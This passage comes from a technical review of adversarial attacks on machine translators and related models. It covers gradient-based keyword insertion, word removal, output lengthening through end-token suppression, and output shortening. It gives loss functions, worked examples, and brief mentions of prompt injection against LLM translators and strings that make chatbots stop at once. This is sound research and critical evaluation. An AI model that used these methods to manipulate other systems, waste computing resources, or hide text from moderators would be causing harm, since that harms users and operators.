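The language model helped most with difficult keywords. For "guerre", the altered inputs had an average similarity of 0.83 to the originals, as measured by a sentence encoder, compared with 0.73 for *Seq2Sick*. When the keyword was a word the translator already ranked second at some position, *Seq2Sick* was slightly ahead, 0.92 to 0.91. Each average covers only the sentences on which that attack succeeded, so the two attacks are not scored on the same sentences. Sadrizadeh and colleagues suggest that the language model's embeddings explain the advantage, but the attacks also use different loss functions.

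Projection guarantees a valid token, but a token isn't always a whole word. In the example with "programme" as its keyword, the attack replaced "bureaucracy" with "workforc" (as printed in the paper), probably because the translator's vocabulary contains pieces of words. Even the complete word, "workforce", would not be a synonym for "bureaucracy". Language models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and "additional bureaucracy" and "additional workforce" can appear in similar contexts.

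### Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Wang and colleagues avoid nearest-word projection. Their attack keeps a score for every vocabulary token at every position it may change, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Softmax turns the scores at a position into probabilities $p_j$. The attack then adds random noise $g_j$ and applies softmax again:

$$\tilde x_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log p_k+g_k)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log r_j),$$

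where each $r_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The results are weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the correspondingly weighted blend of embeddings. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend comes to a single word.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The noise values are then $-0.19$, $1.03$ and $0.37$.

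| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability plus noise | −0.70 | −0.17 | −1.94 |
| Weight at $\tau=1$ | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Weight at $\tau=0.1$ | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

Word B gets the largest weight in this draw, although word A is more probable. Over many draws, each word ranks first in proportion to its probability, so the search also tries less probable words. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can be backpropagated to the scores.

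A low temperature makes the blend resemble a real word but weakens the gradient. At $\tau=1$, raising word B's score changes its weight at a rate of about 0.25. At $\tau=0.1$ the rate is about 0.05, and it falls further as the weight approaches 1. At a high temperature, the search optimises blends that no one can type. Wang and colleagues draw one real token per position from the final probabilities, and the model may respond to those tokens quite differently than to the blends.

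The method needs white-box access and a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues ran 800 gradient steps per sentence and used a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens. With 30 editable positions, the search adjusts about 1.1 million scores. A search over the translator's 1,024-dimensional embeddings would adjust 30,720 numbers.

Very little keeps the altered sentence close to the original. Wang and colleagues choose the editable positions at random before the search starts, and no term in their loss discourages unrelated words there. The starting scores don't help much either. They are 1 for the original token and $-1$ for each of the 36,547 alternatives. This makes the original about seven times as probable as any single alternative, but taken literally, the scores give it a probability of only 0.02%. In their printed German example, only "Die", "und" and the full stop remain from the original sentence.

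Wu and colleagues' attack, TWGA, uses the same relaxation but adds two language models, one left-to-right and one right-to-left, that penalise improbable sentences. It also requires a new token to match the old one in capitalisation and in whether it is an unfinished piece of a word. To deal with the gap between blends and real words, TWGA takes the token with the largest weight at each position, translates the resulting sentence, and draws new noise if the attack has failed, up to 100 times. The language models favour fluent sentences, but a fluent sentence can still differ in meaning from the original.

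### Greedy rank-and-replace

Greedy search uses real words throughout. It first ranks the input words by influence, for instance by deleting each in turn, as Raina and Gales do. It then tries similar words in place of the most influential one and keeps the substitute that most improves the attacker's score. If the attack has not yet succeeded, it moves on to the next word in the ranking. The best-known example is TextFooler, a word-substitution attack on text classifiers that Di Jin and colleagues published in 2020.

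A black-box attacker can work without gradients, using any score computed from the output, but needs many queries. TextAttack includes a version of *Seq2Sick* that uses greedy search and considers up to 50 embedding neighbours for each word. Ranking the words in a 30-word sentence by influence takes 31 queries, including one for the unaltered sentence. Trying replacements for three words adds up to 150 queries, and trying them for all 30 adds up to 1,500. An attacker with white-box access can avoid most of the ranking queries by using the gradient to estimate each word's influence.

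The sentence stays close to the original because every candidate is similar to the word it replaces, although "similar" again usually means close in an embedding space. TextAttack's version also does not change stop words such as "the" and never changes the same word twice.

The similarity rule also limits what the attack can achieve. When Wu and colleagues used a white-box version of TextFooler to insert a chosen word into translations, it succeeded for fewer than 1% of sentences. Similar source words tend to have similar translations, so the search rarely gets close to producing an unrelated keyword. The attack was far better at removing a word from the translation, because many small changes can do that.

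Greedy search also misses replacements that work only in combination. Suppose the keyword trails by 1.0, one replacement alone widens the gap to 1.2, another alone widens it to 1.1, and the two together put the keyword ahead. The search rejects both. Cheng and colleagues present changing all positions at once as an advantage of their method, and it could help here. But it might still miss such combinations, because the gradient at the original sentence also measures the effect of each embedding separately.

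Wu and colleagues compared four attacks on a transformer translator, a newer design than the recurrent model described earlier. They wanted to remove the translation of a chosen word without editing that word in the source, so they reversed *Seq2Sick*'s loss. They also included Targeted Flips, a token-replacement attack from 2020. Human judges rated altered versions of 100 sentences on which all four attacks had succeeded.

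| Attack | Queries per sentence | Edit distance, as a share of length | Judged meaningful | Judged meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, white-box version | 50 | 7.8% | 30% | 13% |
| Targeted Flips | 1,466 | 6.9% | 26% | 8% |
| *Seq2Sick* | 264 | 14.6% | 21% | 16% |
| TWGA | 30 | 12.2% | 34% | 6% |

The query counts are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues count how often an attack queries the translator but don't specify whether a gradient step is a query. If it isn't, the figure for TWGA leaves out most of its computation.

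Editing fewer tokens did not reliably produce more sensible sentences. TWGA edited more of the sentence than TextFooler but received slightly better ratings, although a difference of four percentage points across 100 sentences could easily be chance. *Seq2Sick* edited the most and received the worst ratings, despite a penalty meant to limit its edits. No attack did well, since even TWGA's sentences fell short of "meaningful" about two thirds of the time.

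## Success rates of keyword attacks and how many successes are invalid

Cheng and colleagues attacked an English–German translator and got a randomly chosen German word into the translation of each of their 500 test sentences, changing an average of 1.8 words per sentence. No other attack in their study did as well, but later work gives good reason to doubt that all 500 translations were wrong.

### What *Seq2Sick* achieved

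The 500 sentences come from Multi30k, a set of short image descriptions, and average 11.5 words. Cheng and colleagues also attacked a summariser, using news sentences about three times as long, taken from Gigaword and two summarisation test sets, DUC2003 and DUC2004. Both models are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with an attention mechanism that gives the decoder access to every input word. The translator was trained on 453,000 sentence pairs and the summariser on 380,000. The keywords were random words from the output vocabulary, excluding stop words such as "the".

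The table gives the success rate for each number of keywords, with the average number of changed input words in brackets.

| Test set | Sentences | Average length | One keyword | Two keywords | Three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30k (translation) | 500 | 11.5 | 100.0% (1.8) | 91.0% (4.0) | 69.6% (5.3) |
| Gigaword (summaries) | 1,000 | 30.1 | 99.8% (2.04) | 96.5% (4.96) | 43.0% (8.86) |
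| DUC2003 (summaries) | 624 | 35.5 | 99.6% (2.25) | 87.6% (5.57) | 38.3% (9.35) |
| DUC2004 (summaries) | 500 | 35.6 | 99.6% (2.21) | 87.8% (5.1) | 37.4% (9.3) |

Three keywords were much harder to fit into a summary than into a translation, probably because the summaries are so short. The original summaries that Cheng and colleagues print have five to nine words, so three random keywords would take up at least a third of the output.

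However, the attacks on the translator changed a much larger share of the input than those on Gigaword. With one target keyword, they changed 16% of the words in an average sentence, compared with 7% on Gigaword. The shares were 35% and 16% with two keywords, and 46% and 29% with three. The claim in the paper's abstract of high success rates with fewer than three changed words is true for one keyword but not for two or three.

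The non-overlapping attack, which has to change the output at every position, succeeded on 84.2% to 86.0% of the summaries, changing an average of 2.17 to 2.90 words. On translations it succeeded 89.4% of the time with an average of 3.5 changed words, a higher success rate than with three keywords, even though it has to change more positions. Any new word will do at each position, while a keyword attack has to produce particular words.

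Cheng and colleagues also tested the attack on a transformer that reads pieces of words. With one keyword, the success rate was 17% lower, and the BLEU score between the original and altered inputs was 0.13 lower, so the attack failed more often despite changing more of the text. They conclude that transformers are more robust, but they changed the tokens along with the architecture. They also don't specify the task or whether "17%" means percentage points.

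The paper's main evidence that the altered sentences keep their meaning is the sentiment check mentioned earlier. This evidence is weak because a text can keep its tone when its subject changes completely. In one translation example, "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" became "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". Neither sentence expresses much sentiment. The check also has no baseline. If the classifier labels most news sentences as neutral, replacing words at random might change the label just as rarely.

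### "War" and easier keywords

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested their own attack and *Seq2Sick* on Marian models, which are transformer translators that anyone can download. For each language pair, they used 1,000 sentences from a 2014 translation benchmark, averaging about 27 tokens. One keyword was the word for "war", "guerre" in French and "krieg" in German. The others varied by sentence and were the tokens that the translator ranked second, tenth or hundredth, each taken from the output position where the token of that rank was closest to being chosen.

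| Keyword | French, newer attack | French, *Seq2Sick* | German, newer attack | German, *Seq2Sick* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.29% | 86.68% | 83.84% | 27.41% |
| Ranked 2nd | 76.13% | 69.26% | 78.60% | 68.66% |
| Ranked 10th | 80.84% | 63.93% | 75.25% | 61.71% |
| Ranked 100th | 85.50% | 61.87% | 80.83% | 62.58% |

The newer attack did better than *Seq2Sick* in every comparison. It was also faster, taking about a fifth of the time to insert "guerre". The comparison may be uneven, because the newer attack gets up to three tries per sentence, each with a weaker similarity penalty. Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report doing the same for *Seq2Sick*.

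*Seq2Sick* did far worse with the German word for "war" than with the French one, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't explain why. The paper prints the German keyword in lower case, but German nouns start with a capital letter. If the attack targeted the lower-case token, it would have been harder to produce than "guerre", because the translator would normally use that token only as part of a compound such as "Weltkrieg" (world war).

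Surprisingly, the newer attack succeeded more often in French as the keyword's rank in the translator's predictions fell from second to hundredth. The less likely keywords did require larger changes to the input, and the average similarity to the original sentence fell from 0.91 for the second-ranked token to 0.84 for the hundredth. *Seq2Sick*'s similarity fell too, from 0.92 to 0.83.

The success rate with "guerre" is high, possibly because the word has an obvious English equivalent. An attack can insert "war" into the English sentence for the model to translate. The second-ranked token may be an article or a word fragment, with no English equivalent to insert.

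Sadrizadeh and colleagues also count a larger loss of translation quality as an advantage of their attack. It lowered the BLEU score of the translation more than *Seq2Sick* did in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was "guerre", where *Seq2Sick* lowered the score by 28% and their attack by 20%. The drop in BLEU is a questionable measure of an attack's strength, because a correct translation of the changed words also lowers BLEU if the reference is a translation of the original sentence.

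### When the translation is correct

The example Sadrizadeh and colleagues give for *Seq2Sick* has this problem. The keyword was "programme", and the attack changed "rescue package" to "rescue Programs". The model translated this as "programmes de sauvetage", which is correct for the altered input.

Cheng and colleagues' examples have the same problem. The attack added "dog" to the English sentence about the swimmers to get "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into the translation. It added "detectives" to two inputs, one of which also gained "apprehended", and "cops cops" to a third to get "police arrest" into the three summaries. Cheng and colleagues point out that the new words and the keywords occur together in the training data, and suggest that the model fails to determine where to focus. But if the input mentions detectives, it is reasonable for the summary to mention police.

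Wu and colleagues measured how common such invalid successes are. They attacked a transformer that translates English into Chinese, using 1,418 sentences from a 2020 news test set with one target word per sentence, and looked up the target words' English equivalents in a bilingual dictionary. When an attack added the target word to the translation, they counted the success as invalid if the altered input contained an English equivalent of that word and the original contained none. In one example, the Chinese word for "sleep" appeared in the translation because the attack had put "sleeping" into the English sentence. When an attack removed the target word from the translation, they counted the success as invalid if the attack had deleted the word's English equivalent from the input.

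The last column of the table below multiplies each success rate by the share of successes that were valid.

| Goal | Attack | Success rate | Invalid, as a share of successes | Valid successes, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | TextFooler, white-box version | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Insert a word | *Seq2Sick* | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
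| Remove a word | TextFooler, white-box version | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

The invalid percentage is a share of successful attacks, so it can't be subtracted from the success rate, which is a share of all inputs. For random replacement, the invalid percentage is larger than the success rate, which would be impossible if both were shares of all inputs. For *Seq2Sick*, the percentages correspond to 839 successes among the 1,418 sentences, and 371 of those successes were invalid. The remaining 468 are 33.0% of the sentences. TextFooler's invalid percentage of 25% is based on only 12 successes, three of them invalid.

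Targeted Flips, which uses gradients to choose replacements, did worse than randomly replacing 30% of the tokens, whether or not invalid successes are counted.

Because Wu and colleagues' method relies on a dictionary, its 33.0% estimate could be too low or too high. The dictionary probably doesn't list "detectives" as a translation of the Chinese word for police, so the method would miss the kind of substitution in Cheng and colleagues' examples. It would also count a success as invalid if the altered input contained a listed equivalent that had nothing to do with the keyword's appearance in the output.

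Wu and colleagues did not test Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack, so no one knows what share of its successes with "guerre", where its success rate was 99.29%, were valid. Applying *Seq2Sick*'s invalid share would be a guess, since the two attacks choose replacement words differently. In the one example that Sadrizadeh and colleagues print for their own attack, the changed word was "bureaucracy", in a different part of the sentence from the keyword, so that success would probably count as valid.

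### A stricter test

To prevent invalid successes, Wu and colleagues propose a test in which the attack may change any word in the source sentence except a chosen one. The attack succeeds if that word's translation disappears from the output. Because the word is still in the source, a correct translation should still include it.

The correct translation of a word can change with the context. Wu and colleagues give the example of "working", which can mean having a job (工作) or having an effect (作用). If an attack changes the rest of the sentence so that the second meaning fits better, the translator should switch from the first Chinese word to the second. An attack therefore succeeds only if it removes every translation of the word that the dictionary lists. The altered sentence should also be fluent and meaningful, because a word in a nonsensical sentence may have no correct translation.

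TWGA, the attack with two language models described earlier, was designed for this test. At each output step, its loss compares the logit of every token in the listed translations with the highest logit among all other tokens. The loss reaches zero when each listed token is below that highest logit by a set margin. TWGA adds these losses over all output steps and never changes the protected source word.

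Wu and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of the older attacks on two English–Chinese translators, an LSTM and a transformer, each trained on 31 million sentence pairs. They chose up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs per sentence and kept only the words that the translator had originally translated correctly. This gave 2,311 test cases for the LSTM and 2,263 for the transformer. A larger test used 53,834 cases from ParaCrawl, a collection of web text.

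| Attack | LSTM, news | Transformer, news | Transformer, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% | 8.24% |
| TextFooler, white-box version | 45.05% | 32.79% | not tested |
| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 34.47% | not tested |
| *Seq2Sick*, reversed | 57.68% | 47.19% | 42.44% |
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% | 57.87% |

TWGA had the highest success rate in all three tests. On the web text, its edit distance was 13.76% of the sentence length, compared with 26.18% for Seq2Sick. On the LSTM, TextFooler and Targeted Flips made smaller edits (7.09% and 5.31%) than TWGA (12.15%).

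Four of the five attacks did worse on the transformer than on the LSTM, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' brief result. This comparison is better controlled than theirs because both models were trained on the same data, but the transformer also translated better (BLEU 38.66 versus 27.49).

The comparison favours TWGA. The test requires all the listed translations to disappear, and TWGA's loss covers all of them. TextFooler and Targeted Flips were set up to remove only the one translation that appeared in the original output. *Seq2Sick* was run with its insertion loss reversed, a use it was not designed for. Wu and colleagues left out Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack because they considered its cross-entropy loss less suitable for this test than a hinge loss.

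The success rates also count altered sentences that aren't meaningful. In the human ratings described earlier, raters judged only 34% of TWGA's sentences meaningful. If that share held for all its successes on the transformer, TWGA would produce a meaningful sentence and a wrong translation for about 25% of the test cases. The other three attacks in those ratings would do so for 9% to 10%. These figures are rough because the raters saw only sentences that all four attacks could break, which may not be typical.

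The stricter test also suggests that *Seq2Sick* might insert keywords into more than the estimated 33.0% of translations if it were not allowed to use their English equivalents. An attack that can succeed invalidly will often do so, even when a valid success is possible. Targeted Flips had about 15% valid successes when it could edit any word, but it succeeded on 34.47% of the transformer test cases when it had to leave the target word alone. This comparison is loose because the test cases differ. White-box TextFooler shows no such gain, with about 33% in both tests.

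Wu and colleagues changed the goal of their test from inserting a word to removing one, which is much easier. White-box TextFooler removed the target word in 84.64% of cases under the older rules but inserted one in only 0.85%. Random replacement removed it in 53.89% of cases and never inserted one. TWGA's 72.91% success rate at removal is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could insert a chosen word. A stricter insertion test could keep the keyword and forbid any edit that adds one of its equivalents to the source.

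Gaps in the dictionary can also inflate the results of the stricter test, because an attack counts as a success if the translator switches to a correct translation that the dictionary doesn't list. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) uses a removal goal that depends less on individual translations. The attack adds one word between two sentences so that the translator leaves out the whole second sentence. This omission is clearly an error because the sentence is still in the source.

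### Keyword attacks on large language models

All of these translators predate 2025, and large language models can now do the same job. There still seems to be no published keyword attack on text translation by these models with success rates comparable to those above. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) comes fairly close, with targeted attacks on speech translators such as Seamless. The attack changes the audio, which can be adjusted very slightly, so it doesn't need to find real words. The results depended on the target language but hardly on the source language.

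*TFL* (2026) targets keywords in the answers of large language models by flipping bits in the model's stored weights instead of changing the input, so an attacker would need a way to alter the model itself. Keywords related to the question were easier to force than unrelated ones. For a question about the first president of the United States, one related keyword was "John Adams" and the unrelated one was "Sakiko".

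The best evidence on whether word replacement still works against newer translators comes from attacks that aim to lower translation quality. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replace tokens using gradients from a separate model that predicts how hard a text is to translate. They don't need access to the translator, so they could test the altered texts on Gemini-3-Flash, a closed Google model, as well as on TranslateGemma, an open translation model, and NLLB, an older encoder-decoder translator.

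The stronger method lowered xCOMET, an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, by 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash, 0.09 for TranslateGemma and 0.13 for NLLB. The score compares each translation with the altered text, so a model doesn't lose points for correctly translating a changed word. This largely avoids invalid successes.

However, the altered texts were often unrelated to the originals. For example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Human ratings of the texts' grammaticality fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5, so some of the loss in translation quality may come from badly written source texts. People rated only NLLB's translations, and those ratings fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals.

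Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite English texts so that they are harder to translate. Ten German speakers rated how accurately NLLB's translations reflected their sources, and the average fell from 56.5 out of 100 for the original texts to 41.3 for the rewritten ones. Grammaticality fell by less than three points. This is the clearest evidence from human raters, but NLLB is an older translator, and the evidence for Gemini-3-Flash comes only from automatic scores.

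Both studies aim to build harder tests for translators, not to control which word appears in the output. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) criticises this way of building tests because the generated texts are often unnatural and reveal little about what makes authentic texts hard to translate.

An attacker may not need to search for replacement words when the translator is a language model that follows instructions. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) prefix a question with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. A correct translation would include the instruction, so answering the question is a real error. An instruction to insert a keyword would bring back the problem of invalid successes, because if the instruction names the keyword, a correct translation would contain it too.

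## Delaying the end token

A model keeps writing as long as some other token has a higher logit than the end token. An output-lengthening attack therefore only has to keep the end token from ranking first, and it doesn't need any particular word to appear. Wang and colleagues presented this as a new problem in 2019.

Output length, like the pass-or-fail test for a keyword, provides no useful gradient. A tiny change to the input embeddings nearly always leaves the length the same, and when the length does change, it jumps, sometimes by hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise a loss computed from the logits.

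### The end-token loss

At output step $t$, the end token's lead over the best other token is

$$d_t=z_t^{(\text{eos})}-\max_{y\neq \text{eos}} z_t^{(y)} .$$

The model stops at the first step where the lead is positive. The loss adds up the leads over the first $k$ steps, but no step can count for less than $-\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{length}}=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\max\{-\epsilon,\;d_t\}.$$

This is Cheng and colleagues' non-overlapping loss with the end token in place of the old word at every position.

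Suppose a model writes two words and stops at step 3, and the margin $\epsilon$ is 1.

| | Lead at step 1 | Lead at step 2 | Lead at step 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | −3 | −2 | +1.5 | −1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Altered input | −3 | −2 | −0.2 | −1 − 1 − 0.2 = −2.2 |

With the altered input, another token scores slightly higher than the end token at step 3, so generation continues to step 4. As in the non-overlapping loss, the floor prevents a large deficit for the end token at one step from offsetting its lead at another.

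A loss computed over three steps does not prevent the end token from having the highest score at step 4. Wang and colleagues compute the loss over the steps of the decoded output, which implies that $k$ grows with the output. If the end token's score at step 4 is 1 higher than the next-highest score, the loss rises from −2.2 to −1.2 even though the output is longer, so loss values are comparable only at the same $k$.

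Wang and colleagues consider this goal harder than producing a chosen caption or keyword, because very long outputs are unlike anything in the training data. However, the loss rules out only the end token at each step, which is a much looser constraint than requiring a specific word.

### The translation experiment

Wang and colleagues attacked a public German–English translator, a four-layer LSTM with attention, using 100 sentences. The original translations were all 75 tokens or shorter, so an output of more than 100 tokens was longer than any of them. The attacks could change 30%, 50% or 100% of the tokens in a sentence, at random positions, but could not lengthen the input.

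The baseline was random search, which made 10,000 random versions of each sentence, or one million per setting. With 30% of the tokens open to change, 79 of the million outputs were longer than 100 tokens. With 50% there were 11, and with 100% there were 3. The longest output had 312 tokens and came from a sequence that originally had six.

Wang and colleagues attribute the better results at 30% to the smaller search space. In a six-token sentence, 30% rounds up to two tokens. With a 36,548-token vocabulary, there are about 1.3 billion ways to fill two given positions and about $2\times10^{27}$ ways to fill all six. But random search covers almost none of either space, so size alone can't explain the difference. The results depend on the share of altered sentences that produce long outputs, which was evidently higher when most of the original sentence stayed in place. A few sentences may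 account for much of the 79, since the count is of outputs, not sentences. If a sentence is already close to producing a very long output, many different small edits might be enough, while a complete rewrite would lose whatever brought it close.

Gradient search, using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation described earlier, showed the opposite pattern. It did best when it could change every token, and 10% of those attacks passed 100 tokens. Extra freedom helps a search that has some guidance on how to use it. In the most extreme case, an input of three tokens gave an output of 575, about 190 times as long. (The paper's abstract claims only 50 times.)

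Wang and colleagues report that gradient search found long outputs 1,000 times more often than random search. That factor roughly fits random search at 30%; at 100%, it would be about 33,000. Both factors compare a full gradient attack of 800 steps with a single random guess. The gradient attacks succeeded about ten times in 80,000 steps, or once per 8,000 steps. Random search at 100% needed about 333,000 translations per success, so the gradient clearly helped there. At 30%, random search needed only about 12,700, and a translation takes less computing time than a gradient step, so random search may have done about as well as the gradient for the same computing time.

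The loss works well on this model, since the attack always succeeded when it could set the embeddings directly. The hard part is finding real tokens with the same effect. The three-token input shows that such tokens exist, but they are rare.

These inputs don't have to keep the meaning of the original sentence. When every token can be changed, the attack only has to preserve the number of tokens. In one example, "Unzufriedene" (dissatisfied people), which the translator splits into three tokens, became "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat". Losing the meaning matters little if the attacker only wants to waste computing time, since the attacker writes the whole input anyway, but it matters much more if the attacker has to hide a change in someone else's text or get past a filter that rejects nonsense.

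Invalid successes, which inflated the keyword results, are much less of a problem for attacks that delay the end token, because no correct translation of a three-token input is hundreds of tokens long.

### Repetition loops

Most of that length comes from repeating one word. The output for "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat" began "Regiment aspects" and then repeated "ICEcat" hundreds of times. Another altered sentence produced a long run of "names", interrupted once by "grammatically". Wang and colleagues report that long outputs often end in repetitions of one or a few words, and that an English–German model's output could end with a long string of question marks.

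Their explanation is that the decoder gets stuck in the same state. A recurrent decoder computes its next state from the current state and the token it has just written. If it writes "names" and the state barely changes, the logits barely change either, so it writes "names" again. Once an attack has caused this loop, it may not need to do anything more to delay the end token. The loop can still end by itself if the state changes a little at each step, and the "ICEcat" output did eventually reach an end token.

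Language models also fall into loops without an attacker. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) gives an example about a lunar crater in which greedy decoding keeps repeating "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". Each repetition raises the probability that the model will produce the word "located" again. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes models that keep looping until they reach the token limit.

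Nonsense inputs may be especially likely to start a loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites earlier findings that models, especially smaller ones, repeat text when their next-token predictions are uncertain. The predictions of Wang and colleagues' translator were probably uncertain for the input "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat", but their paper doesn't measure this.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that repetition causes much of the length. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) compares language models under several length attacks, with and without suppression of the internal coordinates most closely linked to repetition. Suppressing 1% to 20% of the coordinates always reduced the average output length and the rate of repetition. The effect was strong for one attack at every setting but varied for others, so some attacks probably rely on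 loops more than others.

Some later attacks explicitly target repetition, for example by optimising the input to make the model output "Hello There" 24 times. *Chatter Attack* (2026) criticises both this approach and end-token suppression because their objectives include a term for every output token, so a single unexpected token can disrupt the optimisation. End-token suppression is less affected because it accepts any word at the current step, but an unexpected word still changes the logits at all later steps. *Chatter Attack* instead optimises the input to produce a short phrase of doubt at the start of the answer, so that the model keeps generating self-questioning text.

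Despite this criticism, the end-token loss remains useful. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) uses such a loss to attack language models that answer in speech. Removing this loss cut the attack's success rate from 0.84 to 0.12 and the average output from 950 tokens to 289. The attack mostly left the words of the answers unchanged and added much more silence, so an attack can also lengthen output without making the model repeat words.

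### Captioning models

The same loss almost completely failed on Show-and-Tell, an image captioning model. Wang and colleagues tried to lengthen the captions of 500 images and could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range. The attack should have been easier than on translation models, because pixel values don't have to correspond to words. Only one caption, at 25 words, was longer than the 20-word maximum in the training data.

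Wang and colleagues blame the model's strong bias towards captions like those it was trained on and the saturated gates in its LSTM decoder. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes through. When a gate is very close to 0 or 1, changing its input barely changes its value, so very little gradient reaches the image.

An attack can still make a model write more than it did in training. Wang and colleagues also attacked a small model that reads one to three handwritten digits from an image. It never wrote more than three digits on its training images, but it read an attacked image of a single 3 as "3, 3, 5, 3". When the pixel changes were kept very small, neither gradient search nor random search found a longer output. A failed search doesn't prove that none exists, so they also developed a formal verification method, which they ran only on the digit model.

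Other captioning models were easy to attack. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song et al., 2022) attacked four models, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, and increased the number of decoding steps by 115% to 380%. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead, the increases were 409% to 484%. Decoding stopped at 60 tokens, so if ordinary captions have about ten tokens, many captions for the altered images must have reached or nearly reached that limit. These captions were also useless as descriptions, with BLEU scores of 0.03 or less.

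Chen, Song and colleagues use a loss with two parts. The first lowers the end token's logit relative to the probability-weighted average logit at each step. The second does the same to the words of the original caption, because the decoder takes its own previous word as input. After "a dog on a beach", the end token is a likely next choice and hard to suppress. Changing the earlier words can make the sentence seem unfinished, so the end token becomes less likely.

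The second part may explain why this attack worked where Wang and colleagues failed, but the models also differ. The four models were trained on captions of up to 53 tokens, compared with 20 words for Show-and-Tell. This difference fits the explanation that Show-and-Tell resisted Wang and colleagues' attack because of its training data.

### Ending the output early

Researchers have studied attacks that shorten the output far less than attacks that lengthen it, and most of the evidence comes from speech recognition or chatbots. To shorten an output, an attack only has to make the end token score highest at one earlier step. In the example with leads of −3, −2 and +1.5, an attack could empty the output by raising the first lead above zero, whatever happens at the other steps. Short outputs save computing time, but they can do harm by leaving out a warning or hiding text from a moderator who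 reads only the translation.

Wallace, Stern and Song's *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) is the closest study of text translation. They looked for a "suffix dropper", a phrase that disappears from the translation together with everything after it. Because they couldn't access the gradients of commercial translators, they trained their own model on Bing's translations and attacked that. The search began with seven random tokens at the end of the input. It used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements at a time and kept the one that gave the lowest loss when tested.

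The loss is the cross-entropy of the model's original translation, produced before the attack added the phrase. It is lowest when the model reproduces that translation and, assuming the target includes the end token, stops at the same point. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients over many inputs so that one phrase would work on all of them.

In April 2020, Bing's English–German translator dropped the phrase and the text after it, or turned them into only punctuation, for 76 of 100 inputs. In one example, the German translation kept a sentence about a president's birthplace but left out the secret code that followed the phrase. This is a real error because the missing text was ordinary English. The result resembles that of the later NMT-Obfuscator attack, which makes a translator skip a second sentence.

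The evidence is still limited. Wallace and colleagues wrote the 100 test inputs themselves and, because they checked the results by hand, tried the phrase on only one translator. They report the effect of random tokens for another of their attacks but not for the suffix dropper, so some of the 76 might have lost their endings after any nonsense phrase. The translator may also have changed in the six years since.

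Results for speech are much stronger. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked Whisper, an encoder-decoder model that transcribes speech. For each of the eight versions of Whisper, they trained one 0.64-second sound to maximise the probability that the end token comes first, then played it before every recording. On one test set, these sounds left between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts empty, while a random sound had no effect. They failed mainly on long recordings, and even there the average transcript of the smallest multilingual version fell from 75 words to 11.

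The attack was less reliable when Whisper translated the speech into English. The sound trained for transcription still silenced the smallest version at least 94% of the time. On the largest version tested, it worked for 51% of German recordings but only 11% of French ones. Raina and colleagues did not train a new sound for translation, so these rates may understate what an attack could do. These results are limited evidence about attacks on text, because the attack could adjust 10,240 audio values freely without having to find real words.

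*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes strings of characters that make a chatbot choose the end token immediately, whatever text comes before them. The strings succeeded 69.13% of the time when the search could use any ASCII characters, which shows that discrete input doesn't rule out this kind of attack. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports prompts that make a reasoning model return an empty response. Starting the model's output with a single space generally restored normal answers.

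## Length attacks on transformer translators and large language models

Wang and colleagues' attack worked best when it could replace every word of a sentence, but even then only one attempt in ten produced an output longer than 100 tokens. Chen and colleagues attacked newer translators built on transformers with NMTSloth, which makes at most three edits. On one of these translators, changing a single word per sentence made the average output 28 times as long.

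The decoding limits in their survey left plenty of room for this. Nearly all were between 500 and 600 tokens, and the full range was 20 to 1,024. According to Chen and colleagues, developers set high limits only to stop a model that has become unresponsive, for instance in an endless loop.

### How NMTSloth chooses its edits

NMTSloth makes one edit per round. Each round begins with a search for the critical token, the input token that has the most influence on when the output ends. The attack computes

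$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{eos}}+p_i^{o_i}\right),$$

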